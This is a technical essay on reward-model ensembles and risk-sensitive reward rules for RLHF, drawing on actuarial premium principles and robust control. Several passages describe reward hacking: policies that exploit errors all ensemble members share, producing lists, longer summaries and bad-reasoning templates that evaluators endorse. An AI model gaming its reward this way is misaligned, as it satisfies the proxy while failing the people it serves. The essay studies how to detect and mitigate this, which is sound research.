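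In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues gave an early demonstration that reward models with similar accuracy can disagree about which response is best. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times per task, producing 25 reward models per task and size. These models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. For Reddit summaries, the largest ones averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet two models from different pretraining runs picked different responses as the best of the same 16 more than half the time.

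Averaging the models helped because they made different mistakes. Each reward model or ensemble picked the best of several summaries, and its win rate was how often that pick beat a summary from the starting policy. A single large reward model had a win rate of 85.3%. An ensemble of five from the same pretraining run reached 87.3%, and five from different pretraining runs reached 90%. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same data, so it may have shared some of their errors.

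Reinforcement learning then exposed mistakes that all the ensemble members shared. About 8% of responses in the helpfulness data contained lists, but after training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's responses did. Summaries doubled in length. When the researchers trained for factual consistency instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this to how ensembles behave far from their training data, where all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong way. They recommend uncertainty measures that account for distance from the data. Those measures might still miss the lists, because 8% of the training responses contain lists and a single one isn't unusual. The problem is visible only in the share of responses that contain lists.

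Later work explains why the scores themselves cannot reveal a shared error. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each member's error into a part c that all members share and a part d that is its own. For K members,

variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(d)/K,

expected disagreement = Var(d) · (K − 1)/K.

The second line omits the shared part. They also prove a more general result. For any set of scores, raising the true quality of some responses and lowering every member's error on them by the same amount leaves the scores unchanged, so no calculation on the scores can distinguish the two situations. Detecting a shared error therefore requires outside evidence or further assumptions.

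In their tests, four judges were worth about 1.5 independent ones. That implies an average error correlation of about 0.56, and at that correlation even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8 independent ones. The four judges may be worth somewhat more than 1.5, because the tests used another learned judge as the standard of quality, and noise in that standard looks like an error shared by all the judges being tested.

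Adding members to an ensemble reduces the random error in its average reward but does not remove bias. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that as K grows, training on the average of K reward models yields a true reward that approaches the one from training on the average of unlimited models produced by the same method. The gap shrinks like 1/√K, but any bias in the unlimited average remains. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) shows the effect of such bias on grade-school mathematics problems. Training against a panel of evaluators first raised accuracy, but accuracy later fell while the panel's reward kept rising, because the policy had found templates of bad reasoning that most of the evaluators endorsed.

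### Choosing a comparison point

Even in a good ensemble, the spread in scores can be irrelevant to choosing a response. Comparisons determine only differences in reward, so members' scores can differ by a constant across all responses to the same prompt. If three members score response A at 1, 4 and 7 and response B at 0, 3 and 6, each response has a standard deviation of 3. But every member scores A exactly 1 point higher than B, so there is no doubt about which response to give.

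Eisenstein and colleagues point out that such constants make an ensemble's minimum and median meaningless. They add a small multiple of (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))² to the training loss, which pulls the two scores in each pair toward an average of zero. *RewardUQ* uses the same term and warns that practitioners often overlook it. (Multiplying the rewards by a constant is a separate problem.)

The developer still has to decide which response counts as zero. Suppose the candidate reward functions put response A either 5 points above response B or 1 point below it, with equal probability. A risk-neutral agent picks A, but an agent that maximizes its worst-case reward picks whichever response was set to zero.

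| Reference | Possible rewards of A | Possible rewards of B | Worst-case choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 5 or −1 | 0 | B |
| A | 0 | −5 or 1 | A |

The reference has no uncertainty by construction, so choosing it amounts to choosing what the agent does when in doubt. In their appendix, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare three options for their robot:

- The initial state gets a reward of zero under every candidate reward function. A very uncertain robot then stays where it is.
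- The average features from the engineer's test environment get a reward of zero. A very uncertain robot then tries to behave as it would have there.
- Each candidate's rewards are measured from the logarithm of the total of exp(reward) over all possible paths. A path's score is then the log-probability that a robot noisily pursuing that candidate would take it, so a candidate that rates every path low does not dominate the worst case.

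The second option worked best in their small grid worlds. They suspect this was because the test maps resembled the training maps, and they expect the best choice to depend on the situation.

For a chatbot, the closest equivalent is the average reward of several reference-policy responses to the same prompt. The developer subtracts that average from each member's scores before computing the spread. An uncertain agent will then tend to answer as it did before training. The μ in the information-bottleneck penalty plays a similar role, but it averages over all prompts, so an unusual prompt can raise the penalty on every response to it.

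*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also works with differences. It uses the *advantage* A, a response's reward minus the average reward for a group of responses to the same prompt. A Bayesian last layer gives the standard deviation s of the advantage. If the advantage has the wrong sign, training would push the policy in the wrong direction. The probability of a wrong sign is Φ(−|A|/s), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If A and s are both 0.5, that probability is 16%.

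### Checking the estimate on held-out labels

A developer can check the uncertainty estimate against comparisons held out from training. The version below adapts the measures in *RewardUQ* to reward differences, which removes the arbitrary constants.

1. Collect a few hundred pairs of responses, including some from the policy now in training, and have people choose between them.
2. For each pair, compute the reward difference under every ensemble member or posterior sample, and take the mean and standard deviation. Convert the mean, and the points two standard deviations either side of it, into probabilities with σ.
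3. Group the pairs by predicted probability and compare each group's average prediction with how often people made that choice. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the *expected calibration error*. Include each pair in both orders, since the order is arbitrary.
4. Repeat this for the bounds, counting an error only when people's choice rate falls below the lower bound or above the upper one.
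5. Count the confident mistakes, where the whole range favours the response that people rejected.

For example, a mean difference of 2 with a standard deviation of 1 gives a prediction of 88% and bounds of 50% and 98%. If people choose the favoured response in only 45% of such pairs, the lower bound is 5 points too high. *RewardUQ* set limits of 0.05 for the calibration error and 0.01 for the error of the bounds when tuning its models.

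Very wide bounds pass the fourth step automatically, so the developer should also check that the reward model makes more mistakes on pairs with a larger standard deviation. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to error. If calibration is poor, better labels may help. The usual labels omit the strength of each preference, so Hahami and colleagues suggest recording the annotator's confidence and fitting the model with the *Brier score*, the squared gap between the predicted and recorded probabilities.

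The pairs from the current policy matter most. The 25 reward models in "Helping or Herding?" looked equally good on ordinary held-out data, and their differences appeared only under optimization, so the developer should repeat the check as training proceeds. Fresh human labels can also reveal an error that all the models in an ensemble share. Suppose the ensemble confidently predicts that people will prefer the new policy's responses 90% of the time, but they prefer them in only 60% of 400 pairs. The standard error is about 2.4 percentage points, so chance cannot explain the gap.

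Using a stronger model in place of people is risky. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out judges from different model families and found that the judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where developers most need human judgement. A formal guarantee also requires far more data than a spot check. Afrin and Shihab's bound on the error was uninformative with 80 pairs, and they estimate that a useful one would need about 100,000. A few hundred labels can expose a large shared error but cannot rule out a small one.

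## Choosing the form of the penalty

The designer of a cautious agent faces much the same choice as an insurer. An insurer that charges only the average claim will eventually run out of capital, so it adds an extra amount called the *loading*, and actuaries have spent decades comparing formulas for it. These formulas carry over to the agent with a change of sign, because the insurer sets its price above the expected loss and the agent sets its valuation below the expected reward. If π(X) is the premium for an uncertain loss X, the matching value of an uncertain reward r is −π(−r).

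### Premium formulas as reward rules

Suppose an ensemble of ten reward models scores two outputs. Eight score output A at 3 and two score it at −2. All ten score output B at 1.5. If we treat the ten scores as the whole posterior, A has a mean of 2, a variance of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. B has no uncertainty, so every rule below values it at 1.5.

The chapter *Premium principles and Risk measures* in Kaas and colleagues' textbook *Modern Actuarial Risk Theory* lists ten formulas called premium principles. Six have a natural counterpart for rewards.

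| Premium principle | Premium for a loss X | Reward rule | Value of output A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net | E[X] | Mean reward | 2 |
| Variance | E[X] + b·Var[X] | Variance rule | 1 (b = 0.25) |
| Standard deviation | E[X] + k·SD[X] | Standard-deviation rule | 1 (k = 0.5) |
| Exponential | (1/a) log E[exp(aX)] | Entropic rule | 0.65 (a = 0.5) |
| Percentile | Smallest amount that covers the loss with probability 1 − ε | A low percentile of the reward | −2 (ε = 0.1) |
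| Maximal loss | Largest possible loss | Worst-case rule | −2 |

A risk-neutral agent picks A. With these settings, every other rule picks B.

The percentile rule is the crudest of the six, because it ignores how bad the outcomes below the cutoff are. It values A at −2 when ε is below 20% and at 3 otherwise. With ε = 25%, the agent therefore values A above A's mean score, and would still do so if the two dissenting members had scored it −200.

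### Four tests for a rule

Actuaries judge these formulas by the properties they satisfy. The table below lists four properties that matter for rewards, with entries from Kaas and colleagues.

| Reward rule | No rip-off | Translation invariance | Additivity | Iterativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Variance | no | yes | yes | no |
| Standard deviation | no | yes | no | no |
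| Entropic | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Percentile | yes | yes | no | no |
| Worst-case | yes | yes | yes | yes |

*No rip-off* means the premium never exceeds the largest possible claim. For rewards, it means the agent never values a response below the lowest reward the posterior allows. Gerber (1974), in *On Additive Premium Calculation Principles*, gives a case where the variance principle violates this condition. If a claim is 0 or 10 with equal probability and b = 0.3, the premium is 5 + 0.3 × 25 = 12.5, which is more than the policy could pay out. By the same arithmetic, the variance rule assigns −2.5 to a response worth 0 or 10 with equal probability.

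The standard-deviation rule fails too. Gerber and Jones (1976), in *Some Practical Considerations in Connection with the Calculation of Stop-Loss Premiums*, show that its premium can even fall as a loss becomes more likely. The same problem arises with rewards when a response has a 10% chance of being worth 10 and is otherwise worth 0. Its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 3, so with k = 1 the agent values it at −2. The agent would therefore choose a response that is certainly worth 0 over one that is never worse and might be much better. The variance rule makes the same mistake at b = 0.3, where it values the uncertain response at −1.7.

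*Translation invariance* means that adding a constant to every possible loss adds the same constant to the premium. This property matters for reward models because their zero point is arbitrary. All six rules have it, but many rules based on a utility function do not. Suppose an agent uses logarithmic utility and a response is worth 1 or 9 with equal probability. The certainty equivalent is √(1 × 9) = 3, so the agent prefers a sure 4 to the gamble. If the developer adds 100 to every score, the certainty equivalent becomes √(101 × 109), or about 104.9, and the agent prefers the gamble to a sure 104.

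*Additivity* means that the premium for two independent risks together is the sum of their separate premiums. The standard-deviation rule is not additive. If it marks down each of 100 responses by 1 point, the separate penalties add up to 100, but the penalty on the total is only 10 if the errors are independent, because the standard deviation of the total grows with the square root of the number of responses. The penalty therefore depends on whether the developer counts a long task as one item or as a hundred.

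Additivity does not cover errors that several responses share, and these matter most in reward hacking. The agent in the earlier example gives 1,000 responses, each worth 10 or 0. If a separate coin flip decides each one, the entropic rule with a = 0.1 values the total at about 3,800, but if a single flip decides them all, the value is 6.9. Consistent with this, the review *Measurement and Pricing of Risk in Insurance Markets* (Tsanakas and Desli, 2005) lists a higher charge for positively dependent risks among the exponential premium's defining properties. An agent gets this protection only if it applies the rule to the total, because applying the rule to each response and adding up the results treats the errors as independent. The developer therefore has to decide whether a risk parameter is meant for a single response or for everything the agent does.

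*Iterativity* means that the insurer can calculate a premium in stages and get the same answer as calculating it all at once. Kaas and colleagues give the example of a driver whose accident rate is itself uncertain. The insurer could first find the premium for each possible rate, then treat those premiums as an uncertain loss and price that.

Suppose the developer splits the ensemble into two groups of five. All five members of one group score output A at 3, while the other group has three scores of 3 and two of −2. With a = 1, the variance rule (b = a/2) gives A a value of 0 when applied to all ten scores together. When applied to each group separately, it gives 3 and −2, and applying it again to those two values gives −2.63. The entropic rule gives −0.42 either way. Iterativity matters most when an agent acts over many steps, because its information then arrives in stages.

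Of the six rules, only the mean, the entropic rule and the worst-case rule pass all four tests. All three come from one formula, since the entropic rule becomes the mean as a approaches zero and the worst case as a grows without limit.

### Gerber's theorem

The table compares only six candidates, so a better one might be missing. Gerber addressed this by considering every premium that an insurer could derive from a utility function u. The insurer charges the premium P at which taking on the risk S is exactly as good as doing nothing:

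E[u(P − S)] = u(0).

Actuaries call this the *zero-utility principle*. The reward version is the largest amount c that could be subtracted from an uncertain reward r before the agent would prefer a reward of zero, so that E[u(r − c)] = u(0). Gerber requires u to be nondecreasing and concave, and fixes its units by setting u(0) = 0 and u′(0) = 1. The theorem is that such a premium is additive if and only if u is linear, which gives the mean, or exponential, which gives the entropic rule.

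One direction is easy. If S₁ and S₂ are independent, then E[exp(a(S₁ + S₂))] is the product of E[exp(aS₁)] and E[exp(aS₂)], and taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The other direction builds a large risk out of many tiny ones:

1. Take a loss of size 1 that happens with a tiny probability q. Since u has slope 1 near zero, its premium is close to −q·u(−1).
2. Combine n independent losses of this kind, and let n grow while q shrinks so that nq stays equal to λ. The number of losses then follows a Poisson distribution, and additivity fixes the total premium at −λ·u(−1).
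3. That premium must also satisfy the zero-utility equation for the Poisson total, whatever the value of λ. The same holds for losses of any size z. Differentiating the equation twice at λ = 0 gives

u(−2z) − 2u(−z)u′(−z) + u″(0)u(−z)² = 0.

This equation relates the utility of a loss of 2z to the behaviour of u at z. Its only continuous solutions that pass through zero are the linear and exponential functions, with a = −u″(0).

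Goovaerts (1992), in *Letter to the Editors*, credited the theorem to Gerber, but the journal's editors pointed to an earlier paper by Pfanzagl (1959) on preferences that do not depend on initial wealth.

Requiring the premium to be iterative leads to the same two functions. Goovaerts and De Vylder (1979), in *A Note on Iterative Premium Calculation Principles*, cite another 1974 proof by Gerber that a zero-utility premium is iterative only if u is linear or exponential. They extend the result to a wider family of premiums, where the only other iterative members apply a function v to the loss X, take the expected value, and then invert v, giving v⁻¹(E[v(X)]).

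The rules in that last group include the ordinary certainty equivalent, and for them translation invariance requires the function v to be linear or exponential. Kaas and colleagues prove this by adding a small chance of a unit loss to a fixed amount x. For the premium to shift with x, the ratio v″(x)/v′(x) must be the same at every x, and only linear and exponential functions have a constant ratio. For reward models this is a stronger argument than additivity, because it doesn't require believing that an agent should treat independent risks separately, only that the agent averages a utility function and that its choices shouldn't depend on an arbitrary zero.

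### Rules without a utility function

Someone who rejects expected utility has more options. *Monotone Additive Statistics* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2021) drops the utility function and requires only that, for bounded rewards, the values of independent risks add up and a response that is never worse than another gets at least as high a value. Every such rule is a weighted average of entropic certainty equivalents with different risk parameters, possibly including the mean, the lowest reward and the highest.

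One such rule gives half the weight to the mean and half to the worst case. It values output A at 0 and is fairly easy to explain, unlike the entropic rule. But it fails iterativity, because the two-stage calculation with the two groups of five described above gives 0.375.

When the posterior is normal, the choice among these averages hardly matters. Mu and colleagues show that any average over finite risk parameters then reduces to the mean minus c/2 times the variance, where c is the average risk parameter. The Bayesian last layer produces a normal posterior, so a developer who uses that layer can apply the variance rule and get exactly the entropic answer. Differences appear when the posterior is lopsided, as it is for output A.

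A theorem also supports the variance rule. In *Two Moments for Risk-Monotone Additive Statistics*, Whitmeyer (2026) considers rules that give a finite value to every distribution with finite variance, including long-tailed ones. The rules must also be additive, leave sure rewards unchanged, and never give a higher value when a reward becomes more spread out around the same mean. Only the mean minus a non-negative multiple of the variance meets these requirements. If the rule must also handle distributions with infinite variance, only the mean qualifies.

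The entropic rule does not qualify because its value is minus infinity for some long-tailed rewards. Mu and colleagues cite a related proof that, on the same large class of distributions, the mean is the only additive rule that never penalizes a response for being better. A developer who expects long tails therefore has to give up additivity, a finite value in every case, or the guarantee that the rule never penalizes improvement. For an agent that searches for high scores, losing that guarantee seems worst when the risk parameter is large, since the variance rule can then penalize a response just because a few members score it very highly.

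These theorems show which formula follows from which properties, but not which properties a developer should want. Tsanakas and Desli describe a different list of desirable properties for insurance, in which doubling every loss doubles the premium and combining risks never raises the total charge. The exponential premium does not satisfy all of them. They also report an objection by Goovaerts and others that the right properties depend on the problem. On this view, an insurer might reasonably use one rule to set its total capital and another to divide it among its business lines.

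For a learned reward, translation invariance follows from the data, and the no-rip-off condition is hard to dispute when the posterior is trustworthy. Additivity is convenient for unrelated prompts and iterativity for long tasks, but a chatbot that writes a single reply needs neither. The case for the entropic rule is therefore good but not conclusive, and its strength depends on what the agent is for.

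### An adversary who pays for changing the odds

The entropic rule also follows from the robust-control argument for caution, in which an adversary perturbs the agent's beliefs. Hahami and colleagues apply this to reward models. The agent believes that the reward of a response has distribution p. An adversary replaces p with another distribution Q to make the expected reward as low as possible, but pays a cost that grows with the KL divergence between them. The value of the response is

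min over Q of { E_Q[r] + (1/a) · KL(Q ‖ p) }.

A small a makes changes expensive, so Q stays close to p. A large a makes them cheap. To solve the problem, define

Q*(r) = p(r) · exp(−a r)/C, where C = E_p[exp(−a r)].

This distribution gives more weight to low rewards. Writing out the definition of KL(Q ‖ Q*) and rearranging shows that, for any Q,

E_Q[r] + (1/a) · KL(Q ‖ p) = −(1/a) log C + (1/a) · KL(Q ‖ Q*).

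The final term is zero when Q equals Q* and positive otherwise, so the minimum is −(1/a) log E_p[exp(−a r)], which is the entropic rule. *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility* (2026) attributes this identity to Donsker and Varadhan. The entropic rule describes an agent with exponential utility, and the minimization over Q describes Hansen and Sargent's agent, which distrusts its own model.

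For output A at a = 0.21, the adversary raises the probability that the two dissenting members are right from 20% to about 42%, which lowers the expected reward from 2 to 0.92. The adversary's penalty for this change adds 0.58, bringing the total to 1.50, the same as for output B.

The variance and standard-deviation rules also differ in how they restrict the adversary. Suppose it can alter a normal posterior with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Its best move is to lower the mean by some amount δ and leave the spread alone, which gives a KL divergence of δ²/(2σ²). If each unit of divergence adds 1/a to the value the adversary is trying to minimize, it chooses δ = aσ², and the minimum is μ − aσ²/2, as in the variance rule. If it instead faces only a fixed limit η on the divergence, it lowers the mean by σ√(2η), as in the standard-deviation rule. A developer who can say how wrong the posterior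 might be has a reason to use a fixed limit, although the resulting penalty for a set of independent responses is not the sum of their individual penalties.

### Expanding the entropic rule

When the posterior isn't normal, expanding the logarithm shows what the variance rule leaves out. Hahami and colleagues give

−(1/a) log E[exp(−a r)] = μ − aσ²/2 + a²κ₃/6 − a³κ₄/24 + …

Here κ₃ is the average cubed deviation from the mean, which is negative when the long tail is on the low side, and κ₄ measures how heavy the tails are compared with a normal distribution's. When a = 0, only the mean is left. Stopping after the variance term gives the variance rule with b = a/2. When a is very large, the average of exp(−a r) depends almost entirely on the lowest score, which gives the worst-case rule. The mean, variance and worst-case rules, which developers had been using on ensembles as separate heuristics,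 are therefore limits or approximations of one formula.

Output A has κ₃ = −12 because its two low scores are far below the mean. The variance rule has no κ₃ term, so at moderate values of a it penalizes A less than the entropic rule does.

| Risk parameter a | Entropic value of A | Variance-rule value of A (b = a/2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 1.78 | 1.80 |
| 0.21 | 1.50 | 1.58 |
| 0.25 | 1.38 | 1.50 |
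| 0.5 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| 1 | −0.42 | 0 |
| 3 | −1.46 | −4 |
| very large | close to −2 | falls without limit |

An agent using the entropic rule switches from A to B near a = 0.21, and one using the variance rule switches at 0.25. This difference is small compared with the uncertainty about what a should be. At a = 3 the two rules differ greatly, because the variance rule gives A a value of −4 even though no member scores it below −2. An agent using the variance rule would then prefer an output that all ten members score at −3 to A.

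The variance rule also penalizes scores above the mean as heavily as scores equally far below it. An output that eight members score at 1 and two score at 6 has the same mean and variance as A, so at a = 0.5 the variance rule gives both 1.00. The entropic rule gives the new output 1.41 and A only 0.65. Gerber made the same complaint about insurance, where the dangerous risks have a long tail of large claims. In a reward model, a minority of very low scores may be the only sign that most of the ensemble has overrated the output, so a rule that gives them extra weight is worth having.

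Despite this, Hahami and colleagues recommend the variance rule as the default for small ensembles, because three to ten members are too few to estimate κ₃ or higher cumulants. With so few members, the exact formula also gives too high a value on average, and the error grows with a. This is partly because a small ensemble can miss low rewards entirely. If the true posterior has a 20% chance of −2, an ensemble of five has a 33% chance of having no member that gives −2, and neither rule would then apply any penalty.

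The sampling problem also weakens the objection to values below every member's score, because the ten members are only a sample and the real posterior may extend lower than any of their scores. If the scores looked like draws from a normal distribution with mean 2 and variance 4, then −4 would be the correct entropic value at a = 3, but they don't, since eight are identical and the other two are far lower.

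A developer can reasonably compute both values, since this takes almost no extra work once the scores exist. If the values are close, the choice doesn't matter. If they are far apart, the posterior is lopsided or *a* is large, and the developer should look at the individual scores before trusting either value.

### Why the Bayesian derivation rewards uncertainty

Hahami and colleagues' optimistic rule, (1/a) log E[exp(a r)], differs from the entropic rule only in its signs. At a = 0.21 it gives output A a value of 2.34, compared with a mean of 2. In the expansion, the variance and κ₄ terms change sign but the κ₃ term does not, so for a symmetric posterior the bonus is the same size as the entropic penalty.

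The reversal occurs because the derivation starts from *control as inference*, which treats exp(a r) as the probability that a response is optimal. A response can then score well if it would be excellent under a few candidate reward functions, because the exponential makes those candidates dominate the average. The adversary is replaced by an ally who moves probability toward high rewards and incurs a penalty for doing so.

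That is useful when the agent can find out the truth by acting. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) gives an example with many actions. One is known to give a reward of 1, another gives either 2 or −2, and the rest give slightly less than 1. If the agent will choose more than three times, it should try the unknown action once, because if the reward is −2, it would lose 3 points relative to the safe action just once.

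The usual version of control as inference uses only the average payoff of the unknown action, which is 0, so the agent will probably ignore it. O'Donoghue and colleagues fix this by including the uncertainty, which produces an optimistic exponential rule called K-learning. With a = 1, the formula (1/a) log E[exp(a r)] gives the unknown action a value of 1.32, higher than that of the safe one. *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization* (2023) builds on the same rule and gives the agent a risk-seeking utility function so that it explores.

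An agent training against a fixed reward model gets no correction from the true reward. If it tries an output that the model overrates, it receives the same inflated score again, and training makes the output more common. Optimism then speeds up reward hacking. Whether uncertainty should earn a bonus or a penalty depends on whether the agent will observe the true reward after it acts.

Control as inference does not require optimism. *Risk-sensitive control as inference with Rényi divergence* (2024) replaces the KL divergence in this method with the Rényi divergence, which has an adjustable order 1 + η. A positive η gives risk-averse policies, a negative η gives risk-seeking ones, and the limit as η approaches zero is risk-neutral. *Equivalence Between Continuous-Time Risk-Sensitive Control and Rényi Divergence Minimization* (2026) extends the result to systems that change continuously. Both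 papers deal with randomness in a system's behavior rather than uncertainty about the reward, but they show that the designer sets the attitude to risk by choosing the divergence.

### Penalizing regret

All the rules so far score each output on its own. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, instead have the agent minimize its worst-case regret, measured against the best policy under the same candidate reward function.

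Suppose the agent must choose between output A and a bad output that all ten members score at −1. The worst-case rule picks the bad output, because −1 is higher than A's lowest score, −2. Choosing the bad output gives a regret of 4 points if the eight members are right about A, while choosing A gives a regret of only 1 point if the two dissenters are right. A rule that minimizes the largest regret therefore picks A.

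The largest regret is 3.5 points for A and 1.5 for B, so an agent that has to pick one picks B. An agent that can randomize does better by giving A 30% of the time and B the rest, which limits its expected regret to 1.05 points whichever group is right. The method typically hedges like this. As the allowed error in the reward model grows, the best policy spreads out until it gives every response equal probability, which would make a language model produce gibberish. The size of the allowed error therefore matters as much here as the risk parameter does elsewhere.

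Regret depends only on differences between scores, so the developer doesn't have to choose a comparison point. But the agent still plans for the worst candidate, regardless of how probable it is, and the ranking of two outputs can change when a third becomes available.

Wang, Liu and Blanchet tested the method using a separate "gold" reward model to measure quality. Training with the regret correction reached a peak gold score of 1.43, against 1.27 for the same algorithm without it. Guarding against the worst-case value reached only 0.79, lower than training with no protection. These results come from one benchmark, and the worst case here is taken over every reward function within a set distance of the learned one, rather than over the members of an ensemble. Still, they suggest that a penalty justified in theory can reduce quality more than the reward hacking it prevents.

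## Choosing the size of the risk parameter

Eight reward models score output A at 3 and two score it at −2, while output B has a certain score of 1.5. Under the entropic rule, the agent switches from A to B when its risk parameter a reaches about 0.21. The theorems do not determine what value a should take.

Insurers choose the risk parameter a based on the chance of bankruptcy they can tolerate. Economists base it on how large an error could go unnoticed in the data. Machine learning researchers usually try several values and keep the one that performs best, although one recent proposal is to reuse the number from the KL penalty. For A and B, these procedures give values of a from about 0.15 to 20.

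### A budget for losses

An insurer holds a reserve u and wants the chance of ever using it up to stay below a small number ε. It can achieve this by charging the exponential premium with

a = |log ε|/u.

In his 1984 lecture *Premium Calculation from Top Down*, Bühlmann credits Bruno de Finetti (1939) and Gerber with showing that an insurer that always charges this premium keeps its chance of ruin below exp(−au).

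An agent has no bank account, so the developer has to decide what the reserve means. One reasonable choice is the largest total shortfall, compared with always giving the safe response, that the developer would tolerate. The proof then carries over:

1. Let g be the agent's gain on one prompt, which is the true reward of its response minus the reward of the safe one. The agent picks an uncertain response only if its entropic value is at least the safe reward, which is the same as requiring E[exp(−a g)] ≤ 1.
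2. Let G be the total gain so far. If the errors on different prompts are independent, the average of exp(−a G) is a product of such terms, so it never exceeds 1.
3. Suppose G has a probability q of ever falling to −u, and stop the count when it does. At that moment exp(−a G) is at least exp(au). The average is still at most 1, so q · exp(au) ≤ 1, and q is at most exp(−au).

With ε = 1% and u = 20, a is 4.6/20, or 0.23. A is then worth 1.44, so the agent picks B. With u = 30, a is 0.15, A is worth 1.65, and the agent picks A. When A turns out to be bad, it is 3.5 points worse than B, so a reserve of 20 covers five bad answers in a row and a reserve of 30 covers eight.

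The reserve u affects a more than the probability ε does. Tightening ε from 1% to 0.1% raises a by half, while halving u doubles a. Insurers can calculate a sensible reserve because capital has a price. Bühlmann picks the u that minimizes the sum of the risk loading and the return that investors demand on the reserve, which gives u = σ√(|log ε|/(2i)), where σ is the standard deviation of total yearly claims and i is the required return. Tolerating a shortfall in reward has no market price, so a developer has to choose u by judgement.

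Bühlmann also insists on working "from top down", meaning that the insurer sets the parameter for its whole business before pricing individual policies. In one of his examples, an insurer with 25 policies and a required return of 5% should hold a reserve of 81.71, which gives a = 0.056. When the business doubles, the best reserve rises to 115.56 and a falls to 0.040. For a chatbot that answers millions of prompts, a reserve of 30 points is far too small. A reserve of 10,000 gives a = 0.00046, which makes the agent almost risk-neutral about any single answer.

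That is fine for independent errors, but step 2 fails when responses share an error. If one flaw determines A's value on every prompt, an agent that always picks A has a 20% chance of losing 3.5 points on every prompt. In that case it would be more than 30 points behind after nine prompts, so the chance of ruin is 20%, not the 1% the formula gave.

The developer can partly fix this by applying the rule to the total reward from all responses that share a flaw. For 1,000 such responses, the entropic value of the total is 1,000 times the value of one response at a risk parameter 1,000 times as large. So a = 0.00046 acts like 0.46 on each response, and the agent rejects A. This requires the developer to know which responses share a flaw.

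### Copying the KL coefficient

Hahami and colleagues propose a default of a = 1/β, where β is the coefficient of the KL penalty. This choice requires no new judgement. The variance rule then subtracts σ²/(2β).

There is some logic to tying the risk parameter to β. A small β lets the policy move far from the reference and exploit more of the reward model's errors, so the agent needs more caution. How the developer combines the ensemble's scores hardly matters when β is large, because the policy stays close to the reference. The units also match, since β has units of reward.

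The size of the penalty is harder to defend. With β = 0.05, a is 20, and the variance rule scores A at 2 − 20 × 4/2 = −38. The entropic rule scores A at −1.92, so both rules pick B.

The policy divides each score by β before taking the exponential, so the log-odds of a response depend on

μ/β − σ²/(2β²).

Reducing β therefore increases the penalty faster than the reward. At β = 0.05, A's higher mean adds 10 to its log-odds against B, and its variance subtracts 800. Under the entropic rule, the agent would value A above B only if β were above 4.8. But at β = 5, the policy would favour a response known to be two points better by only 1.5 to 1. The default thus allows the agent to take a risk like A only when β is so high that training hardly changes its behaviour.

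A large a also magnifies errors in the estimated variance. If a response has a true variance of 1, the penalty at a = 20 is 10 points, and the typical 71% error in a five-member ensemble's variance estimate changes that penalty by about 7 points. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that calibration becomes essential at their default, and that a freely tuned coefficient may have been compensating for badly calibrated ensembles.

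They also say that the two coefficients do different jobs and "need not coincide", and that they used the same value for both for simplicity. Their more general version gives the adversary a coefficient of cβ, so that a = 1/(cβ). For the agent to switch from B to A at β = 0.05, c would have to be about 96. The general version therefore allows any attitude to risk, and the developer still has to find c.

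### Errors too small to detect

In robust control, a represents the agent's distrust of its own model, expressed as an adversary that shifts probability toward low rewards. Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003), in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, argue that the agent should guard against shifts small enough that the available data would probably not reveal them. If the data would easily expose an error, someone would already have corrected it.

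Hansen, Sargent and Wang (2002), in *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing with Filtering*, turn this into a procedure. The developer picks a value of a and works out the adversary's distribution. An imagined statistician then sees n observations, which are equally likely to have come from the agent's distribution or the adversary's, and chooses the distribution that makes the data more probable. The *detection-error probability* is the chance that the statistician chooses wrongly. It is 50% when a = 0, because the two distributions are identical, and it falls as a rises. The developer chooses a target probability, such as 20%, and adjusts a until the detection-error probability matches it.

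There is a simple formula when the agent's distribution is normal with standard deviation σ, because the adversary then only lowers the mean, by aσ². The statistician should therefore choose whichever mean is closer to the average of the observations, and errs when that average falls on the wrong side of the midpoint, which is aσ²/2 from either mean. The average has a standard error of σ/√n, so

error = Φ(−aσ√n/2),

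where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. A target error of 20% requires aσ√n/2 = 0.84, which gives a = 1.68/(σ√n).

For a reward model, an observation could be a trusted judgement of how good one response of A's kind is. With σ = 2 and 16 such judgements, a is 0.21 and the agent narrowly prefers B. With 17 judgements it switches to A, and with 100 it uses a = 0.08. A's distribution is far from normal, but the formula works fairly well here. At a = 0.21, the adversary raises the share of bad As from 20% to 42%. For someone trying to tell those two rates apart by checking 16 responses, an exact calculation gives a 17% chance of error, and the formula gives 20%.

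It makes sense for caution to fall as evidence accumulates, but neither of the previous procedures has this property. *Minimizing Sensitivity to Model Misspecification* (2018) uses a similar idea for statistical estimates. It lets the squared size of the feared error shrink in proportion to 1/n, so the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as a does here.

The target error rate is a matter of convention. With 16 judgements, a target of 30% gives a = 0.13 and the agent picks A, while a target of 10% gives a = 0.32 and it picks B. Hansen and colleagues say only to use "a reasonable number". In an example with 200 quarters of economic data, Anderson and colleagues find an error rate of 24% when aσ is 0.10, 8% when it is 0.20 and 0.2% when it is 0.40. They consider values of aσ somewhat below 0.20 hard to detect and a value of 0.40 easy to detect.

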